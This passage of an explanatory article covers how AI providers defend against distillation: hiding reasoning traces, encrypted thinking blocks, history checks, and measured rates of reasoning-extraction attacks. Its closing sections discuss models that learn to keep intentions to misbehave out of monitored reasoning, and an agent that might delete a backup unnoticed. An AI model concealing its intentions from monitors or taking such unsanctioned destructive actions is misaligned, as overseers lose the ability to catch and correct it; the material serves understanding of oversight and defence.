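The campaigns have grown since Lambert wrote. By his assumptions, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about nine times his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Anthropic also reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected significantly improved a model. This supports the view that distillation can help a lot, but it doesn't show how much it helped any particular Chinese model. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and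 without the copied answers, and only the accused companies have everything needed to do so.

The disagreement affects what governments should do. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around US restrictions on chip exports, and that the restrictions remain useful because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Lambert thinks that limiting chip sales would achieve far more than trying to stop distillation. He considers distillation almost impossible to prevent while access is spread over so many accounts and services. A company could offer its best models only inside its own products, but he doesn't expect any leading developer to give up its API soon.

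## 2025 and 2026: hiding the reasoning and checking the conversation around it

A provider that can't keep all distillers out can still withhold the outputs that would help them most. The obvious candidate is the reasoning trace, the text some models write while working towards a final answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls these traces a prime target for copying because they reflect how a model gets from a question to an answer. OpenAI adds that a trace can reveal information the final answer leaves out.

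### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the company's documentation for developers, contains a small example. A user asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is the largest number that divides both. The answer is 21, and the working takes three lines:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A language model learns from text by predicting each token from the ones before it. A student model trained only on the answer has to get from the two numbers to 21 in one step, so it may learn little more than that 21 goes with this pair. Each of the three lines follows easily from the previous one, so a student trained on them can learn to divide, carry the remainder down and stop at zero, a method that works for any two numbers.

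Longer traces also contain material that a polished answer leaves out. According to Anthropic, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. A student model trained on finished bug fixes gets only the fixes that worked. Traces also show how to rule out a wrong explanation, which the student will need to do when its first guess is wrong.

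A reasoning trace also gives the student model more text to learn from than an answer alone. At about 17 bits per token, a 100-token answer can carry at most 1,700 bits, and a 10,000-token trace can carry 100 times as much. But the earlier experiment by Nie and colleagues showed that the number of bits is a poor guide to what a student learns.

### Exact traces compared with summaries

Providers that hide the reasoning trace usually offer a summary, but a student model can also learn from the summary. OpenAI measured how much more a student learns from the exact text and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the design and the scores.

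The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. After a light round of reinforcement learning for both, OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

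The table shows the scores when the students could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
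| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better in all four comparisons. OpenAI concludes that a student trained on large numbers of exact traces, even from permitted work, gains skills beyond the original tasks. It also concludes that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copy can gain. This is partly a safety argument, because a copy may acquire the ability to attack software without the original's training to refuse dangerous requests.

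However, reinforcement learning raised both students' scores by more than training on full traces instead of summaries did. On SEC-bench Pro, it added 29 points to the score of the student trained on summaries, while the advantage of full traces shrank from 12 points to 8. On ExploitBench, that advantage grew from 6 points to 10.

The result could also reverse when less reasoning was allowed. At about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to work at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI used a single starting model and says it will test other students and training methods.

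Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement learning. They argue that a real distiller would do this further training, but that researchers usually test defences before it. In their experiments, students trained on data easily available from current APIs improved as much as students trained on full hidden traces. They expect any defence to fail if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

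The two results conflict, at least for large reasoning budgets, because OpenAI's students still differed after reinforcement learning. OpenAI used only a light round of it, and more might have closed the gap. The tasks and training data may also explain the conflict. In both results, a determined distiller still gets something useful when the exact trace is hidden, but the results differ on how much.

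### A summary for the reader and a locked block

Customers could once read some models' reasoning, as Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recounts, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return it in a form that only the provider can decrypt. In Anthropic's API, a response to a difficult question has three parts:

| Part | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text | A summary of the reasoning, or nothing | The customer |
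| Signature | An encrypted copy of the full reasoning | Anthropic's servers |
| Answer | The reply itself | The customer |

The first two parts make up a thinking block. The customer's software, called the client, sends the whole conversation, including these blocks, back with each new message. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the text that Claude reads. Claude can then continue a long task without working everything out again, although the customer has never seen the reasoning.

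A separate model summarises the reasoning. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, customers get the summary by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. On newer models, the thinking text is empty unless the customer asks for a summary. No setting returns the raw reasoning, and several models may refuse a request to reproduce it in the answer.

A summary hides more of a long reasoning trace than of a short one. In Anthropic's documentation, the summary for a greatest common divisor problem contains all three lines of working, so a student model would lose nothing by learning from it. A summary of a 50,000-token trace must leave out most of the text.

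Encryption also differs from the older format rules because the customer receives the entire trace in encrypted form. Its secrecy therefore depends on both the encryption and the conditions under which the provider's own system will use the encrypted block. When a provider rounds a confidence score, by contrast, it never sends the missing digits, so no later mistake can reveal them.

In August 2026, Snyk showed that outsiders could read such blocks outside the conversation they came from. Providers have since fixed this in their newest models.

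### What has to match

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the rule of the same name, under which Claude can use one of these blocks from an earlier turn only if nothing before it has changed. The API compares the system prompt (which contains the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools (outside programs Claude can call) and every earlier message.

For example, suppose a shop's assistant has answered two questions. The conversation so far consists of the system prompt, the tools, question 1, block A, answer 1, question 2, block B and answer 2. The customer now asks a third question, and the client sends everything back. The table shows which blocks survive different changes:

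| What the client changed | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except adding question 3 at the end | Valid | Valid |
| Shortened question 2 | Valid | Invalid |
| Shortened answer 1 | Valid | Invalid |
| Rewrote the system prompt | Invalid | Invalid |
| Added a tool to the original list | Invalid | Invalid |

A change affects only the blocks that come after it. The system prompt and tools come before everything else, so changing either one invalidates every block.

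A provider could make this comparison without keeping a copy of the conversation. It could compute a hash, the kind of fingerprint used in the computing puzzles of 2022, of everything before the block and include it in the encrypted part. When the block came back, the server would recompute the hash and compare the two.

From the developer's side, the rule works roughly as follows:

1. The client sends the whole conversation, with the new message at the end.
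2. The API checks the text before each thinking block. If anything has changed, it rejects the request with a 400 error, the standard code for a faulty request.
3. Developers can choose to have the API drop the invalid blocks instead. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks.
4. The API also drops any block that the current model isn't allowed to read. This never causes an error, and the customer doesn't pay for the dropped block.
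5. For some models, the API drops blocks that came from an unrelated account, again without an error.
6. Claude reads the remaining blocks, which the customer pays for as input, and answers.

Treating the two cases differently makes sense because a changed history usually comes from the developer's own code, and an error prompts them to fix it. A change of model may not be the developer's doing, for example because some services automatically pass a question to a second model when the first refuses to answer.

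The fourth step mainly keeps stronger models' reasoning away from weaker models, which may have weaker safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If a conversation moves from Fable to Opus and back, the API omits Fable's reasoning blocks for Opus and includes them again for Fable. The customer loses the blocks permanently only if the customer's own software deletes them.

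### Which models and accounts the rule covers

The check on earlier text began with Fable 5.1 and at first applied only to new accounts, as Anthropic told developers. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce it for every account, whatever its age. The table gives the coverage of the main models:

| Model | Accounts subject to the check | Blocks tied to the original account |
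|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. This spared existing customers a sudden change but left the check incomplete on four of these six models. The rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything because those products handle the blocks.

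The tie to an account is separate from the check on earlier text. A block from one of the four models marked "yes" works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, and the API automatically links accounts within the same organisation. An account here means the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own platform and the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the tie. If someone shares or leaks a transcript, a stranger can't use the hidden reasoning in it. Distillers also find it harder to move collected conversations to new accounts after a ban, which matters because banned campaigns have often resumed within hours. The API can also ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

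### A completeness rule for conversations

Preserved thinking extends the completeness rule from a single query to a whole conversation. Under the 2016 proposal, a lender's API answers only applications with every field filled in. Anthropic's API uses hidden reasoning only if the client supplies the entire history that produced it. Both rules reduce the number of different questions someone can ask about the same secret, without shortening the answers.

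A lender's applicant can enter any income as long as the field isn't empty, but the newer rule is stricter, because Anthropic's customer must also leave every earlier entry exactly as it was. It is more lenient in that an incomplete conversation can still get an answer if the developer has chosen to drop invalid blocks. BigML's answers to partial queries exposed more of the tree, whereas Claude answers an altered conversation without using the hidden reasoning, so its answer can reveal less.

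Neither rule limits what someone can ask in a new request. A distiller can start a million separate conversations, leave each one unaltered, and keep the answers.

OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the API automatically drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. 日本時事新聞 lists other changes with the same effect, such as replacing old messages with a summary, shortening a tool's output or changing settings partway through the conversation. OpenAI also prevents its older, less protected models from reading the newer ones' reasoning.

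The main difference is that, by default, Anthropic's API stops a request that breaks the rule, while OpenAI's continues without the reasoning. Developers using Anthropic's API therefore find out about the problem at once, possibly because a customer's conversation has failed. Developers using OpenAI's who don't know about the rule may notice only higher bills or worse answers. However, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned developers about the change in its guide to the model.

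### What the reported successes measure

OpenAI tested its protections with six models in the role of attacker. They saw only what an outside customer would see, and they could change their approach in response to the target's replies. The table shows how often they succeeded on average:

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
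|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Success fell by a factor of 270 for earlier requests and about 25 for current ones. One would expect the history check to help most with earlier requests, since it controls how the API uses old reasoning. But the test doesn't isolate the check's effect, because OpenAI had also changed the model and added several other protections. It trained the model on past attacks so that it would refuse similar ones, and used classifiers to inspect requests and responses. The classifiers also examine what the model sends to outside tools, in case it includes reasoning.

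Even a low success rate can yield some data if there are enough attempts. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in September made 16,000 attempts on its two busiest days. At the average success rates in OpenAI's test, about 8,600 of these would succeed at 54.0% and 32 at 0.2%. The improvement is large, because 32 traces would be useless for training to most distillers. However, it holds only for the attacks that OpenAI's test models produced. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the security firm Xint disclosed a separate flaw that had exposed reasoning.

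Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) instead cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

This is an estimate of actual losses, not the result of a test, which makes it more relevant in principle but harder to interpret. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and the total would fall if distillers moved to another company's models. 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure applies to Anthropic's own platform, although customers can also reach Claude through other companies' clouds. The range is also wide. If distillers used to take a billion reasoning tokens a month, they would now take between 10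 million and 100 million.

The two companies measured different things, so their percentages don't show which of them protects its reasoning better. OpenAI's figure could improve even as the total amount stolen rose, if attackers made enough additional attempts.

Neither figure measures copying from final answers. A distiller can still save Claude's working code, its explanations of a proof or its choice of tools without seeing the hidden text. A distiller can also use Claude to grade another model's work without that text, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, this visible material could be enough to train a student model that then undergoes reinforcement learning. They suggest defences that work on batches of requests, which would mean the provider monitoring queries again.

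For final answers, OpenAI relies partly on its contract with customers. The usage policies that took effect on 20 November forbid customers from using its models or their outputs to create training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model. They also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. Companies that resell direct access to the models need OpenAI's approval in advance. Honest companies will follow these terms, but the terms probably won't deter a distiller that has already broken others by using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

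### The cost to developers

Developers often have good reasons to edit a conversation, but preserved thinking can make these edits fail. A coding assistant that works for hours may produce more text than a model can read at once, so its software replaces older messages with a summary (compaction). Other programs insert reminders into earlier turns, or give the model new tools at a new stage of the task.

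Anthropic replies that developers can do most of this in other ways. Its compaction feature summarises older turns and leaves recent ones word for word, and developers can add or remove tools without editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that edits made on the company's servers never invalidate a block, although the same edits made by the client can. OpenAI likewise recommends adding to a conversation only at the end, and its compaction feature preserves the reasoning that follows.

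An unchanged history also makes requests cheaper and faster for customers, because the API can reuse its stored processing of the earlier text. But developers who adopt these features depend more on one company. They can't control in detail what the provider's compaction keeps, and they can't take the hidden reasoning to a competitor.

Dropping the blocks is easy, but Anthropic recommends it only as a temporary measure because Claude may have to repeat its thinking and produce many more tokens. OpenAI similarly warns about the effects on cost, waiting time and answer quality.

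Customers also pay for reasoning they can't see, because Anthropic charges for every token of the original reasoning even when it returns only a summary or an empty thinking field. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a hidden trace of 20,000 tokens costs $0.80. A customer who sees a 500-token summary can't count the hidden tokens and must trust the bill. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic listed its charges for blocked requests and the work it asks of developers among the drawbacks of its defences. OpenAI didn't state in its November document how often its protections block honest requests, so outsiders can't weigh those errors against the fall in successful attacks.

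### Agents that customers can't audit

O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning they pay for, especially when an agent works for a long time without supervision. The trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong. For example, an agent told to tidy up a company's database might conclude in its reasoning that an old backup is unnecessary. Someone reading the trace could stop the agent before it deletes the backup, rather than discovering the deletion afterwards from its actions.

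Summaries partly answer this objection. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and a newer option lets some models report briefly on their progress between tool uses. A developer can also require human approval before any deletion, which is safer than relying on someone to read the reasoning in time. But the model that writes the summary selects what to include and could leave out the one sentence about the backup, and the customer can't check the summary against the original. Newer models show nothing by default, so the customer also has to know that summaries are an option.

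The encrypted thinking blocks also create a privacy problem. A customer might paste a password into a conversation, and Claude might repeat it in its reasoning. A developer who searches the saved transcript for the password will find it in the message but not in the encrypted block. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove a secret to also delete every thinking block that comes after the secret first appears. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning, which would be nearly all of it if the password came up early in a long task.

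Tying the blocks to an account reduces the danger if such a transcript leaks, because a stranger's account can't use them. But a company that has to find out what personal data its records contain still can't search the blocks, so its only cautious option is to delete them all.

### What researchers lose

Safety researchers want to read a model's reasoning traces because the traces may reveal an intention to misbehave. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to keep such intentions out of the trace. If a company penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write something more acceptable while still behaving the same way.

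*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes several incidents of this kind ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or reasoning). The most recent affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood says that this significantly reduces its confidence that the models' reasoning reflects any intent to misbehave. It also thanks Anthropic for its disclosures, which allowed outsiders to examine the problem.

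Hidden reasoning makes outsiders more dependent on such disclosures. Researchers who see only summaries can't tell whether a reassuring summary reflects an honest trace, a trace that training has made look honest, or an omission by the model that wrote the summary. They can study open models whose reasoning is visible, but the results may not apply to the commercial models that most people use.

A reasonable argument for hiding raw reasoning is that a company that shows it to customers has an incentive to train it to look polite and competent, which could make it less informative. Hiding it removes that incentive, although Redwood's examples show that a company can still train against the reasoning by accident.

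Instead of hiding the reasoning completely, providers could alter it so that it spoils the training of a student model, as in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Customers and researchers would then be reading reasoning that the provider had deliberately distorted. Giving selected researchers the raw traces under a confidentiality agreement seems better for independent checks. It would expose the traces to far fewer people than a public API does, but the provider would still choose who sees them.
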